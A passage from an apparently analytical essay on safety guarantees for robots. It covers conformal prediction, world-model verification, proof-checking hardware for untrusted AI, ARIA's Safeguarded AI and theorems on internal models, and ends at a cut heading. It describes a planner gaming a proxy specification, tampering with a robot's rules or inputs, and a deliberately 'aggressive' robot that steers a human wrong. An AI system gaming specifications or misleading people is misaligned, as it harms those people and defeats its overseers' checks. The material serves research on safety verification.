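Suppose the robot has recorded the errors of 99 earlier predictions of the porter's position. It takes the 95th smallest error, say 40 centimetres, and draws a circle of that radius around its next prediction. If the new error is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every ordering of the 100 errors was equally likely, it is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. There is therefore a 95% chance that it is among the smallest 95 and the porter is inside the circle. This works for any predictor, however bad, although a bad one needs a large circle. Some safety filters calibrate their alarms in the same way.

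Independent draws from one fixed source are exchangeable, but a robot's errors while following one person down a corridor usually are not, because an error at one moment makes a similar error likely at the next. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (2022) assumes that people's paths come from a single unknown distribution. Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues point out in a follow-up paper, *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (2022), that a pedestrian may stop because the robot has come too close, in which case the robot's own behaviour changes the distribution on which its margin depends.

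### Letting the margin adapt

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, drop exchangeability altogether. Their method widens the margin after a miss and narrows it slightly after a hit:

aₜ₊₁ = aₜ + s(a − mₜ)

Here a is the target miss rate, s is the step size, and mₜ is 1 if prediction t missed and 0 otherwise. The working level aₜ sets the margin. When aₜ is 0.05, the margin covers 95% of recent errors. With a and s both at 0.05, a miss lowers the level by 0.0475 and a hit raises it by 0.0025, so 19 hits cancel one miss. If the level falls below zero, the margin becomes infinite and the next prediction cannot miss.

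This keeps the level within fixed limits, which means misses cannot accumulate faster than hits pay for them. After T predictions, however people behave, the miss rate differs from the target by at most

(max(a, 1 − a) + s) / (Ts)

if the level starts at the target. With the values above, this is 2 percentage points after 1,000 predictions but 20 after 100. A robot that aims to miss 5% of the time could therefore miss 25% of its first 100 predictions, which take 50 seconds at two a second. Gibbs and Candès used a smaller step of 0.005 in their experiments on stock-market volatility, because large steps make the margin swing about. With that step and a 5% target, the limit is still 19 points after 1,000 predictions.

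*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this a weaker guarantee than the standard one because it holds only on average over the stream of predictions. The misses can all come at the worst time. Suppose a patient sits still for three minutes while the robot predicts her position perfectly 360 times. The level rises from 0.05 to 0.95 and the margin shrinks to zero. If she then stands up and walks off unpredictably, the robot could miss 20 times in a row (ten seconds) before the margin is wide enough to cover her. Its miss rate over the whole period would be 5.3%, close to the 5% target.

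A miss also does not always lead to a collision, because the patient may leave the margin by walking away from the robot. Even a correct margin does not help if the robot has no safe path around it.

Dixit and colleagues built a planner on the adaptive method and proved that its average rate of safe steps approaches the target, provided that it finds a valid plan at every step. They simulated a drone dodging a thrown frisbee 1,000 times at each of two target levels. The planner found a valid plan at every step in only 84% and 81% of runs, and avoided the frisbee in at least 99% of those. Two comparison methods without this guarantee found plans in 87% to 98% of runs and avoided the frisbee in all of those, though they kept further away from it. Dixit and colleagues suggest adding a backup controller for when their planner finds no valid plan.

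The theorem also covers only predictions one step ahead, which for this drone is a twentieth of a second. The hospital robot in the earlier example travels 6 centimetres in that time and needs 90 centimetres to stop.

### Environments from outside the sample

The central objection to all these methods is that they bound a robot's failures only under the conditions sampled. If engineers sampled deliveries in the old wing, they have no bound for the new one. Adaptive conformal prediction avoids this problem by learning from its misses during use, but some misses have to occur first.

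Majumdar and colleagues answer with a distributionally robust bound, which holds for every new source of environments within a chosen KL divergence of the original. In their example, a limit of 0.0819 covered a shift from mostly small obstacles to an even mix of sizes, which increased the average radius by 11 centimetres. With 5,000 training environments, the ordinary bound on the failure rate was 7.0% for the original source, and the robust bound was 19.7%. The robot hit obstacles in 8.2% of the shifted environments. Even a policy trained on the larger obstacles failed 7.9% of the time, so the ordinary bound could not have held after the shift.

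If wet floors made up 1% of the training environments, a divergence of 0.0819 would allow them to rise to about 7%. But if the source of the sample contained no wet floors, the divergence would be infinite as soon as one could appear, and no finite limit would cover it. This kind of robustness therefore covers familiar conditions that become more common, but not entirely new ones.

Other robust methods use the Wasserstein distance, which measures the shift by how much the old environments would have to change to become the new ones. These methods can therefore cover conditions slightly outside the original range. Either way, someone has to choose the size of the shift in advance, without knowing how different an unknown environment will be.

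Gurgen, Majumdar and Veer (2021), in *Learning Provably Robust Motion Planners Using Funnel Libraries*, combine sampling with worst-case proofs. They sample the traffic or obstacles, but assume only that disturbances such as wind stay within a limit. For each manoeuvre they compute a funnel, a region the vehicle cannot leave while the disturbances stay within that limit, and count a failure if any part of the funnel touches an obstacle.

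The test used a simulated car weaving along a five-lane highway and measured the share of its ten manoeuvres that it failed to complete. A planner trained without funnels or disturbances had a bound of 16.66%, but its failure rate exceeded that, at 17.38%, once disturbances were present. The planner with funnels had a bound of 16.23% and a failure rate of 14.44%. The result supports using limits for whatever engineers can bound physically and samples for the rest. The traffic still has to come from the same source as the samples.

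Car makers face the same difficulty. ISO 21448, a 2022 standard, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as when a camera misreads an unusual scene. It sorts scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. For known hazardous scenarios, engineers improve the design or restrict where the car may drive, and test the result. They search for unknown ones by driving in varied conditions, argue that any they have not found are acceptably rare, and keep monitoring the cars after release. The standard does not require them to prove that no unknown hazardous scenarios remain.

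That argument usually needs statistics, and the 3/n rule shows how much driving that can require. American traffic kills roughly one person per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death, on roads representative of those it will use later and without changing its software.

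## The case for proofs relative to a world model

A driverless fleet's safety record can become a poor guide to its future safety if the cars change how people drive. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of human drivers who become more aggressive around driverless cars once they are used to them. The paper proposes that engineers write a mathematical model of how the world may behave, specify which outcomes are unacceptable, and prove that the machine avoids those outcomes in every case the model allows. If drivers may become more aggressive, the model has to include that possibility. The paper is mainly about future AI systems, including ones more capable than people, but its examples include cars and household robots.

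### A model, a specification and a verifier

A "guaranteed safe" system, in their sense, needs three things besides the machine itself:

- The world model takes the current state of the world and an action, and returns the possible next states with their probabilities. If nobody knows the probabilities, it returns a set of probability distributions instead of one.
- The safety specification gives every combination of policy and world model a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that the robot hits someone.
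- The verifier calculates that number, or a limit on it, and produces a certificate that other people can check.

The system passes if the number falls within a permitted range, which Dalrymple and colleagues think society should ideally set by collective deliberation.

Suppose the hospital robot turns a corner at 1.2 metres per second and can see only 1 metre ahead. According to the world model, a trolley stands just out of sight on at most 5% of trips, and the floor is polished on at most 1%. The robot brakes at 0.8 metres per second squared on a normal floor and at half that on a polished one. The specification allows it to hit a trolley on at most 0.1% of trips.

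Ignoring reaction time, the robot needs 0.9 metres to stop on the normal floor and 1.8 metres on the polished one, so it hits a trolley only when the floor is polished. If trolleys and polish are independent, that happens on at most 0.05% of trips, which is within the limit. But cleaners may push trolleys into the corridor to polish a side room. If polish and trolleys always come together, the figure is 1%, ten times the limit. A verifier that considers every distribution compatible with the two percentages would return the 1%. The engineers could then slow the robot to 0.85 metres per second at corners. It would stop in about 0.9 metres even on the polished floor, and the verifier would return zero.

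### Who holds the model

Winfield's consequence engine also contains a world model, but the robot uses it to choose its next action. In guaranteed safe AI, the verifier uses the world model, and outsiders can read it and object to it. A cleaner who knows nothing about robotics, for example, could point out the mistake about the trolleys.

The two also handle uncertainty differently. The engine on the e-pucks predicted one future for each action, with everyone walking in a straight line, whereas the verifier must cover every future the model allows. For people, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a class of possible behaviours and checking the specification against each. The safety layer described earlier did this by allowing for a porter moving in any direction up to a maximum speed.

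If safety is proved relative to a world model, the robot's controller can be a neural network that nobody understands. Engineers could instead try to make the controller readable and prove its safety directly, but Dalrymple and colleagues expect a readable world model to be easier in many cases, just as the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well. The verifier still needs a small model of the robot, including how hard it brakes, but the controller doesn't have to contain that model.

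### Levels of assurance

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if engineers could make it work. World models run from 0 to 5:

- 0: no explicit model, with the assumptions hidden in the training data.
- 1: a trained simulator that nobody can see inside.
- 2: a learned system that generates causal models, tested against models that scientists wrote.
- 3: causal models that human experts have fully audited.
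- 4: models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of the laws of physics.
- 5: no world model, because the specification holds in every possible world.

Specifications range from level 0 to level 7. At level 1, human judges rely on intuition, and at level 2, a black-box AI interprets instructions written in ordinary language. Level 3 is a hand-written formal rule for a limited property, such as avoiding collisions. Level 4 uses neural networks to recognise concepts that are hard to define. Level 5 combines AI-written parts that humans have audited, and level 6 is a comprehensive hand-written specification. Level 7 would encode everything humans might want in all contexts.

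Verifiers are ranked from level 0 to level 10. Levels 1 to 5 are increasingly systematic testing. Verifiers at levels 6 and 7 would eventually cover every input if they ran forever, and one at level 8 can also report how much it has left to cover. Level 9 gives a sound upper limit, possibly zero, on the probability of failure, and level 10 adds a proof short enough for people to read. Strong guarantees require a verifier at level 8 or above.

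On these scales, Mitsch and colleagues' proof about wheeled robots would probably get a 9 for its verifier and a 3 for its specification. Winfield's engine would get a 0 as a verifier because it provides no figure for how often the robot will fail.

The top level for world models is less useful than it sounds. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that without a world model, engineers can verify only how a machine's outputs relate to its inputs. They could prove that, in any possible world, the robot never orders its motors to exceed 1.2 metres per second, but not that it never hits anyone.

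### Hardware that demands a proof

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make a stronger claim that resembles Winfield's, arguing that mathematical proof is "the only path which guarantees safe controlled AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can do. In their scheme, an untrusted AI writes a program and a proof that the program meets a human specification. Secure hardware checks the proof and runs the program only if the proof is valid. The motors of a robot built this way would respond only to commands that came with a valid proof.

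The scheme works even if the AI is much cleverer than its makers, because the AI cannot prove a false theorem and checking a proof is far easier than finding one. Dalrymple and colleagues say a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough for a checker. Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to discover the algorithms and then rewrite them as ordinary code, so the programs will generally not be neural networks, which are too messy to verify.

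As AI gets better at finding proofs, the result depends more on the parts no proof covers, such as a robot's braking figure. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that trust then concentrates in the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people have to audit carefully.

### ARIA's programme moves away from robots

Ammann directs Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) started in mid-2024 to put these ideas into practice. An earlier version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page describes a planned platform to maintain world models and specifications and check certificates. ARIA meant to demonstrate the approach on cyber-physical systems, in which software interacts with physical processes.

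It has since changed course twice. Dalrymple, then in charge, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he had dropped plans to fund a dedicated machine-learning team because general-purpose models were improving faster than he expected. ARIA redirected the £18 million for that work to its tools. It then moved its demonstrations to cybersecurity, where it is funding eight projects with £22 million, and cancelled a planned call for cyber-physical applications. Existing projects will run to their scheduled end.

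The programme has published little on physical systems so far. ARIA highlights a team working on pharmaceutical supply chains. The team has interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models of their processes and begun working with industrial partners. Neither the programme's page nor Ammann's thesis of May 2026 reports a robot with a certificate. The thesis mentions "robotics in human environments" once, in an appendix of possible applications. The programme runs until the end of 2027.

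ARIA changed course mainly because of the speed of AI progress and the growing threat of cyberattacks, so the change doesn't show that the method fails on robots. But Dalrymple also said that feedback loops are much faster in information technology, which is a disadvantage for robotics. Engineers can test a verified firewall against thousands of attacks overnight, but to test a claim about tyres on a hospital floor, someone has to drive on it.

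### Dickson's objections

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and that nobody can turn the physical world into one. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to show that bugs in the onboard software would not make it fail, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes around 20% of the risk to software. If that is right, perfect software would have lowered the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

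Dickson first objects that complete models do not exist. Tegmark and Omohundro want DNA synthesis machines that require a proof of safety, and Dickson replies that predicting a new virus's effects would require simulating the whole human body over years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. Zac Hatfield-Dodds says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that such proposals require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

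This objection is much weaker against a hospital robot, which needs only the maximum walking speed that the safety layer assumed for a porter.

Dickson's second objection, about initial conditions, is more serious for robots. Even a perfect model needs accurate data about the present, and he complains that Dalrymple and colleagues mention this only in a footnote. His example is again from biology: Google's scientists took years to map a millionth of a human brain, and the map produced 1.4 petabytes of data. A robot in the hospital might lack data on how much grip the next two metres of floor will give it.

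He also asks how anyone could know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. A factory may have fitted a faulty part, or someone may have altered the circuits. Dickson concludes that any such proof needs intensive and continuous physical inspection. The proof about the hospital robot would go out of date when its tyres wore down, when a technician replaced a brake, or when the hospital laid a new floor. Ben Goertzel, quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), worries that a safety proof might lapse the next time physicists revise their theories, but tyre wear would make this one out of date much sooner.

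In the comments on Dickson's post, Omohundro replied that physicists already have complete laws for everything in ordinary experience, and that engineers can design systems to be verifiable instead of trying to verify existing ones. Another commenter answered that nobody derives friction from those laws. Engineers use different simplifications for friction, fluids and semiconductors, and mostly rely on measurements. For example, they measure the grip of a hospital floor with a weight and a spring balance. But Omohundro's point about design still holds. A hospital can choose a floor whose grip barely changes when it is wet, which makes the model's assumption about braking much safer.

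### Conservative models and run-time checks

Dalrymple and colleagues, who do not claim that engineers can model everything exactly, say the model should err on the side of caution by allowing more than could really happen. For example, a proof that allows porters to change direction instantly still holds for real porters, who can't, but the robot then has to go more slowly or keep further away.

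Such proofs are also more feasible in narrow domains. A commenter on the Alignment Forum accused Dickson of attacking a more ambitious proposal than the one in the 2024 paper. The paper suggests synthesizers that cannot make certain listed pathogens, and this does not require simulating a human body. For a robot, the equivalent is a proof about three mapped corridors on one ward.

Finally, engineers can check the assumptions while the robot works, as ModelPlex does, and switch to a backup if any fail. In Dalrymple and colleagues' driverless-car example, the backup has its own world model with weaker assumptions and has to meet only a smaller core specification.

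Some doubt about the model always remains, and Dalrymple and colleagues show how to include it. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof that covers n steps holds in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

A robot that updates its plan twice a second takes 57,600 steps in an eight-hour shift. With ε at one in a million, the guarantee for the whole shift is 94.4%. To reach 99.9%, ε would have to be about one in 58 million. Most model errors hurt nobody, so the true risk may be far lower, but a guarantee can't be based on that possibility.

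The engineers also have to justify the value of ε. If their only evidence is experience, then by the 3/n rule from the previous section they would need about 3,000 shifts in which the model was never wrong. So they still need samples even with the proof, but they only have to test whether the world behaves as the model allows, rather than every combination of robot, porter and trolley.

Dalrymple and colleagues have two more general replies. One is that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably must itself have a good model of the world, so good models must be possible. This may be true of a scheming superintelligence, but a delivery robot can break someone's hip without any plan, and so without a good model. The other is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and they at least write theirs down. That is a good reason to prefer explicit models,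 but writing assumptions down does not make a model accurate enough for a guarantee.

Dickson accepts part of this argument. He expects that verifying approximate onboard models will help make driverless cars safer and save thousands of lives, but he would not call the result a guarantee. If a guarantee is a proof under stated assumptions, much of the disagreement is about how often those assumptions will be true. They could be true nearly all the time for a slow robot on a well-kept ward, but are much less likely to be true in a collapsed building.

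### Writing down what counts as harm

Even a perfect world model does not determine which outcomes are bad. Dalrymple and colleagues' example specification for a household robot includes "ensuring no harm comes to humans", but a verifier needs a formula. They offer a starting point in an appendix. Every outcome gets a utility between 0 and 1, and the model also contains a default utility, which is what a person could normally expect in that situation. Roughly, an action harms the person if it causes an outcome whose utility is below the default and a different action would have led to a better outcome.

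Suppose the robot visits another ward first and a patient waits 20 minutes in pain for her tablets. Her outcome has a utility of 0.6, and prompt delivery would have given her 0.8. The robot harmed her if the default is 0.7, but not if the hospital sets the default at 0.5 because patients waited even longer before it bought the robot. The verifier can calculate harm from either default, but it can't determine which default is right.

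Engineers can replace "harm" in the specification with a proxy, such as contact while moving. Proxies work less well once a capable planner optimises against them, a problem known as Goodhart's law. A robot told to save time without touching anyone could drive straight at a frail patient and stop a centimetre from her shins. It would satisfy the specification every time, even though patients would soon learn to jump out of its way.

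Some harms are also difficult to simulate. Dennis and Fisher point out that simulation can predict collisions but is not effective for judging risks to a person's autonomy, or to privacy within a small group such as a family and its carers. Dennis and colleagues wrote their verified consequence engine in a language that takes the ethical priorities as given, and they say this language is too simple for many situations in the home. Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are fundamental as well as practical.

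Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most approaches to AI safety need some kind of specification, and that it is often easier to write one for the whole system than for its parts. Nobody has a formula for what a pedestrian looks like to a camera, but "the car does not hit a pedestrian" is fairly easy to formalise. Specifying the whole system works well for collisions but helps less with side effects, as a commenter on Dickson's post explained with a software example. Engineers can prove that a program does what they want, but to prove that it never sets off an unknown bug in someone else's server, they would have to describe everything the program might affect. The robot parked across the fire exit poses the same kind of problem.

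### One changed line of code

A robot can also predict harm accurately and cause it anyway. Vanderelst and Winfield demonstrated this in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2016) with two small humanoid Nao robots. One played a human who had to choose between two buttons on the floor without knowing which was correct. The other was her assistant, which knew the answer and had a version of the consequence engine.

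About once a second, the assistant considered five actions: doing nothing, walking to either button, or pointing at either button. It worked out which button the "human" was heading for, then predicted where they would both end up after each action. It assumed that she would go wherever it pointed. Each of them then got a score:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

Here d is the final distance from the wrong button in metres. Anyone standing on the wrong button scores 0.08, and anyone a metre or more away scores almost 1.

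Vanderelst and Winfield then changed the single line that combined the scores. The ethical version used the human's score, the competitive version used the robot's own, and the aggressive version used the human's score with a minus sign in front. If the "human" is heading for the wrong button and the buttons are at least a metre apart, two of the five actions compare like this:

| Assistant's action | Where the "human" ends up | Ethical score | Aggressive score |
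|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Wrong button | 0.08 | −0.08 |
| Point to the correct button | Correct button | 1.00 | −1.00 |

When the "human" headed for the wrong button, the ethical and aggressive robots made the same prediction, but the ethical robot pointed her to the correct button and the aggressive robot did nothing. When she headed for the correct button, the aggressive robot pointed her to the wrong one. The competitive robot ignored her and went to the correct button itself.

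The paper shows only three repetitions of each case, and the "human" always followed the assistant's advice, which a real person might not. Neither limitation matters much, because the paper claims only that the change is easy to make. The aggressive robot also needs accurate predictions of which advice will make the human lose. A more accurate model would therefore make the ethical robot more helpful and the aggressive one more harmful.

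A verifier offers no protection if someone tampers with the specification first. If they reversed it, the verifier would correctly certify that a policy meets the reversed specification, and the certificate would pass every check.

### Securing the rules and the inputs

An attacker could make the ethical version of the assistant behave exactly like the aggressive version without changing its scoring or its ethical rule. At the start of each trial, the experimenters told the assistant which button was correct. If someone had switched that information, the ethical version would have waved the "human" away from the correct button and let her walk to the wrong one.

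Research on ethical machines has often set this problem aside. Dennis and Fisher describe a governor for autonomous weapons that vetoes unlawful attacks. Its designers call accurate target identification a major assumption of their research, and their case studies supply the necessary information in advance.

Vanderelst and Winfield consider making the robot authenticate its rules with a secure server and disabling the robot if the check fails. They doubt this would stop a determined hacker or an unscrupulous manufacturer, and conclude that preventing misuse requires legislation. A robot that shuts down whenever it loses its connection could also block a corridor.

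Tegmark and Omohundro would build the check into the hardware, so that the robot could not run altered code. Dalrymple and colleagues would add sensors that erase their own cryptographic keys when they detect tampering, after which the robot would stop trusting their data. They also warn that attackers have broken formally verified systems by exploiting the physical hardware. But in HACMS, an American defence programme, verified software components withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a crewed helicopter, according to Ammann. ARIA's cybersecurity work could therefore help protect a robot's rules, even though that work is no longer aimed at robots.

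Such protection covers the data only once it is inside the system. In Vanderelst and Winfield's laboratory, overhead cameras located each robot by the reflective beads on its helmet. Moving the helmet to a different robot would have misled the assistant without breaking any cryptographic keys.

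## Is a self-model necessary for safe behaviour?

None of the four rivals to Winfield's approach requires a robot to simulate itself. The "only" in his conjecture could still be right if every good enough controller contains a self-model, whether or not its designers put one there. Several theorems since 1970 seem to prove something like this. In *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, Thobani (2024) lists papers that cite two of these theorems as support for internal models, including papers in psychology and neuroscience and one that gives advice to new graduate students in robotics.

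### Conant and Ashby's good regulator

The oldest of these theorems comes from Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*. A system is in some state S, a regulator responds with an action R, and the two together determine an outcome Z. The regulator succeeds if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, which Conant and Ashby measure by its entropy:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

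Here p(z) is the probability of outcome z. Entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same, and one bit (with logarithms to base 2) if there are only two possible outcomes and they are equally likely.

"Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System" (Conant and Ashby, 1970) proves that the simplest regulator that minimises the entropy of outcomes always responds to the same system state with the same action. An optimal regulator can use several actions in one state only if they all lead to the same outcome. Otherwise, shifting probability from one action to another would make the outcomes' probabilities more unequal and lower the entropy. The regulator can therefore keep one action for each state and drop the rest without raising the entropy.

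Suppose a trolley stands on one side of a corridor and the robot has three possible actions:

| | Steer left | Steer right | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley on the left | Contact | No contact | No contact |
| Trolley on the right | No contact | Contact | No contact |

Four quite different robots all achieve an entropy of zero:

- One steers away from the trolley.
- One always stops, wherever the trolley is.
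- One tosses a coin to decide between steering away and stopping.
- One steers into the trolley every time.

The coin-tossing robot has no fixed mapping, so Conant and Ashby would call it "unnecessarily complex". The other three count as models of the corridor, including the robot that ignores the trolley and the one that always hits it. Conant and Ashby noticed that very different outcomes can share the same minimal entropy, but set this aside as a complication that did not affect the proof. They also described a criterion much closer to safety, keeping the outcome within a set of good ones, but did not use it in the theorem.

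The standard criticism is that a mapping from states to responses is hardly a model. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, says that the claim in the original paper's title is false if "model" has its usual meaning. The theorem shows that a noise-free optimal regulator behaves as if it first worked out the system's state and then chose an action, not that it actually does so. Thobani gives the example of a golfer on a green whose slope sends every putt into the hole. A putter fixed at 63 degrees is then an optimal regulator, and by the theorem's definition it is a model of where the hole is.

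### The internal model principle

Control theorists have a more rigorous result, the internal model principle of Francis and Wonham (1976). As Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, summarises it, a controller that cancels a class of disturbances perfectly has to contain a copy of the process that generates them. The original principle requires three conditions:

- The machine is linear, with finitely many variables and fixed parameters.
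- A process of the same kind generates the disturbances.
- The controller drives the error to zero in the long run, and still does so if the machine differs slightly from its specification.

Suppose a 60-kilogram delivery robot climbs a ramp of about 2 degrees, which takes roughly 20 newtons of extra force. Its controller applies 100 newtons for every metre per second by which the robot is too slow, so the robot stays 0.2 metres per second too slow all the way up. Adding an integrator, which sums the speed error over time, removes the problem. The integrator's output grows until it reaches 20 newtons and then stays there, even though the error is now zero. The integrator is the copy that the principle requires, because it can produce a constant output with no input, and the pull of the ramp is a constant force.

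The internal model principle does prove that a model is necessary, but it gives little support to Winfield, because the integrator models the disturbance rather than the robot. The principle also applies to perfect regulation, whereas safety usually means staying within limits. A robot that climbs a ramp 0.2 metres per second too slowly endangers no one, and engineers can allow for the same error on the way down by lowering the speed limit. The steering of a wheeled robot is also nonlinear, and Ruffini notes that nonlinear versions of the principle need further conditions.

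Thobani examines a 2018 version that drops the assumption of linearity and finds that its definition of a model is too broad. A bicycle's suspension spring meets the definition on suitable terrain, because the spring's length mirrors the height of the ground, but nobody can run the spring in advance to predict the terrain ahead. Thobani shows that the definition would even count a rock on a beach as a model of the waves, and argues that a real model has to make predictions that something uses to guide its behaviour.

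Ruffini's algorithmic version needs neither linearity nor perfect regulation. He treats the world and the regulator as two computer programs and measures the world's output by the length of the shortest program that reproduces it. Let Δ be the number of bits by which the regulator shortens that program, and M the number of bits the world and regulator programs share. Given the output, the probability of any particular pair of world and regulator is at most C × 2^(M − Δ), where C is a constant. A regulator that saves many bits is therefore very unlikely to have little in common with the world. This probability rests on the assumption that short programs are more likely than long ones, so the result does not rule out a good regulator without a model. The result also concerns how regular the output is, which does not establish safety, since a robot that hit the same wall every ten seconds would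 produce very regular output.

### Beliefs that an observer can attribute

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) defines a good regulator in a way that suits safety much better. The agent has an internal state x, its environment has a state y, and an observer decides which pairs (x, y) are good. The agent is a good regulator if there is a set of good pairs that the system never leaves once it is inside.

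The observer can use this set to assign beliefs to the agent. When the agent is in state x, it "believes" that the environment is in one of the states paired with x. Virgo and colleagues proved that after each action and sensor reading, the new beliefs include every state of the environment that a perfect reasoner, starting from the old beliefs, would still consider possible. The result holds for every good regulator, not only the simplest.

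The safety layer that Mitsch and colleagues verified illustrates how little machinery this takes. Their proof depends on a condition that stays true for as long as the robot moves, namely that everyone is further away than v²/2b + Vv/b. Treat the robot's speed v as its internal state, and this condition defines a set of the required kind. At 2 metres per second, with the braking and walking speeds used earlier, the robot "believes" that nobody is within 2.6 metres. At rest, it has no beliefs about where people are. Nothing in the robot has to store or simulate any of this, since an engineer could infer the belief from the speedometer. (Virgo and colleagues prove the theorem for deterministic systems, but say it would be straightforward to extend it to systems with several possible next states, such as a porter who may turn either way.)

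Virgo and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their theorem can be trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so the belief attributed to it never changes, but it still satisfies the theorem. So do the simple agents that artificial life researchers have built without any apparent model. Virgo and colleagues reject Conant and Ashby's conclusion that designers must build a model.

The theorem attributes to the agent a model of its environment, even when the agent regulates itself. If a robot keeps its own battery cool, for example, the theorem attributes to it beliefs about the room. However, the observer chooses where the agent ends and the environment begins. If the observer draws the boundary around the control software, the wheels and brakes are part of the environment, so beliefs about the environment include beliefs about the robot's body. Whether a robot has a self-model can therefore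 depend on where the observer draws the boundary.

### What a competent agent has to know

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a much stronger result in *General agents contain world models*. They ask what someone could learn about an environment just by watching which actions a capable agent chooses. The environment has finitely many states, the agent can see which one it is in, and every state can be reached from every other. The probability P of moving from one state to another after a given action never changes.

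A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, such as reaching a certain place and then taking a certain action, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent satisfies a regret bound if, for every such goal, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. With δ at 0.1, it does at least 90% as well as the best. Richens and colleagues proved that its choices then determine an estimate of every P, with an error of at most

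√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

Suppose the robot slips 10% of the time when it brakes at a certain spot. The bound on the error, in percentage points, is:

| | 10 sub-goals | 100 sub-goals | 1,000 sub-goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 90% as good as the best agent | 14.9 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| At least 50% as good | 20.0 | 6.0 | 1.9 |

How accurate an agent's model must be depends far more on the length of its goals than on its success rate. Even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model if its goals are long enough. For very competent agents with long goals, the model's error shrinks even faster, roughly as δ/√n + 1/n, where δ is the failure rate and n is the goal length.

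The proof gives the agent either-or goals. Engineers could ask the robot to brake at the spot 100 times and slip either at most k times or more than k times. The robot must commit to one alternative with its first move, for example by turning left or right. A competent robot picks the likelier one. If it slips about 10% of the time, it will pick "more than k" when k is 2 and "at most k" when k is 20. Its choice switches when k is about 10, so engineers can estimate the slip rate without looking inside the controller.

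Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of this procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell at about the predicted rate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

They also proved that agents with only immediate goals need no such model. We can't learn anything useful about the probabilities from such an agent, even if it is optimal.

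*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, as long as δ is below one half. The limit is needed because an agent that tossed a coin between the two alternatives would always do at least half as well as the best, but its choices would reveal nothing about its world model. Randomising makes the recovered model somewhat less accurate. For the 10% slip rate, goals with 201 sub-goals and an agent at least 90% as good as the best, the error bound rises from 3.2 to 5.4 percentage points. Cifuentes also shows that choices between two sequences are enough to recover the model from a deterministic agent.

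In the extension to agents that cannot see the whole state, the goals still refer to the true state of the world, so an agent can achieve a goal without knowing it has done so. Cifuentes notes that if engineers instead define the goals in terms of sensor readings, an agent may be optimal without knowing the world behind the readings. For example, a robot can learn never to trigger its bump sensor and still know nothing about the contacts that the sensor misses.

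### Competence is not safety

These results are about world models, but they come closer to a self-model than the earlier theorems do. If the state includes the robot's position and speed, the transition probabilities depend on how its body responds to commands. For example, the probability that the robot slips after braking depends on its tyres, load and brakes. A robot that is good at many long tasks must therefore have learned something about its own dynamics. It need not have learned anything about its sensors or controller, which the transition probabilities leave out.

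The step from competence to safety is harder, for several reasons.

**Rare events can go unlearned.** Suppose a child runs out of a side room on one trip in 1,000. If an agent is at least 90% as good as the best possible agent at goals with 100 sub-goals, its model's estimate of that probability can still be off by as much as 0.47 percentage points, nearly five times the probability itself. This error bound falls below the true probability only when the goals have more than 2,200 sub-goals. Richens and colleagues point out that agents may never have to learn such unlikely events, but in a hospital these may be the events that injure people.

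A regret bound allows some failures. An engineer could set the goal of avoiding contact with people for the next 100 steps. If the best possible agent always managed this, an agent with a regret bound (δ) of 0.1 could still hit someone on one run in ten. A robot that never leaves its charging bay would hit nobody, but the theorem would not apply to it because it would fail almost every delivery.

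The theorem assumes that the environment's probabilities stay fixed, whereas Winfield is mainly interested in environments that depart from what anyone expected. An earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt (2024) is more relevant. According to Richens and colleagues, it shows that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of it. This is probably the closest thing to a proof of Winfield's intuition, but it too is about performing well, not avoiding harm.

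An agent can have a model without using it for safety. Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's policy contains a model, but they say explicitly that this doesn't show the agent plans with it. A delivery robot might contain accurate information about its stopping distance but have no safety filter that uses it. Vanderelst and Winfield's aggressive robot used its predictions to make the human lose. Richens and colleagues suggest extracting the hidden model and using it to check the agent's plans, which could supply a world model for the proofs that Dalrymple and colleagues want. But Richens and colleagues leave practical extraction methods to future work, and the extracted model would be least reliable about rare events.

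### Robots that manage without one

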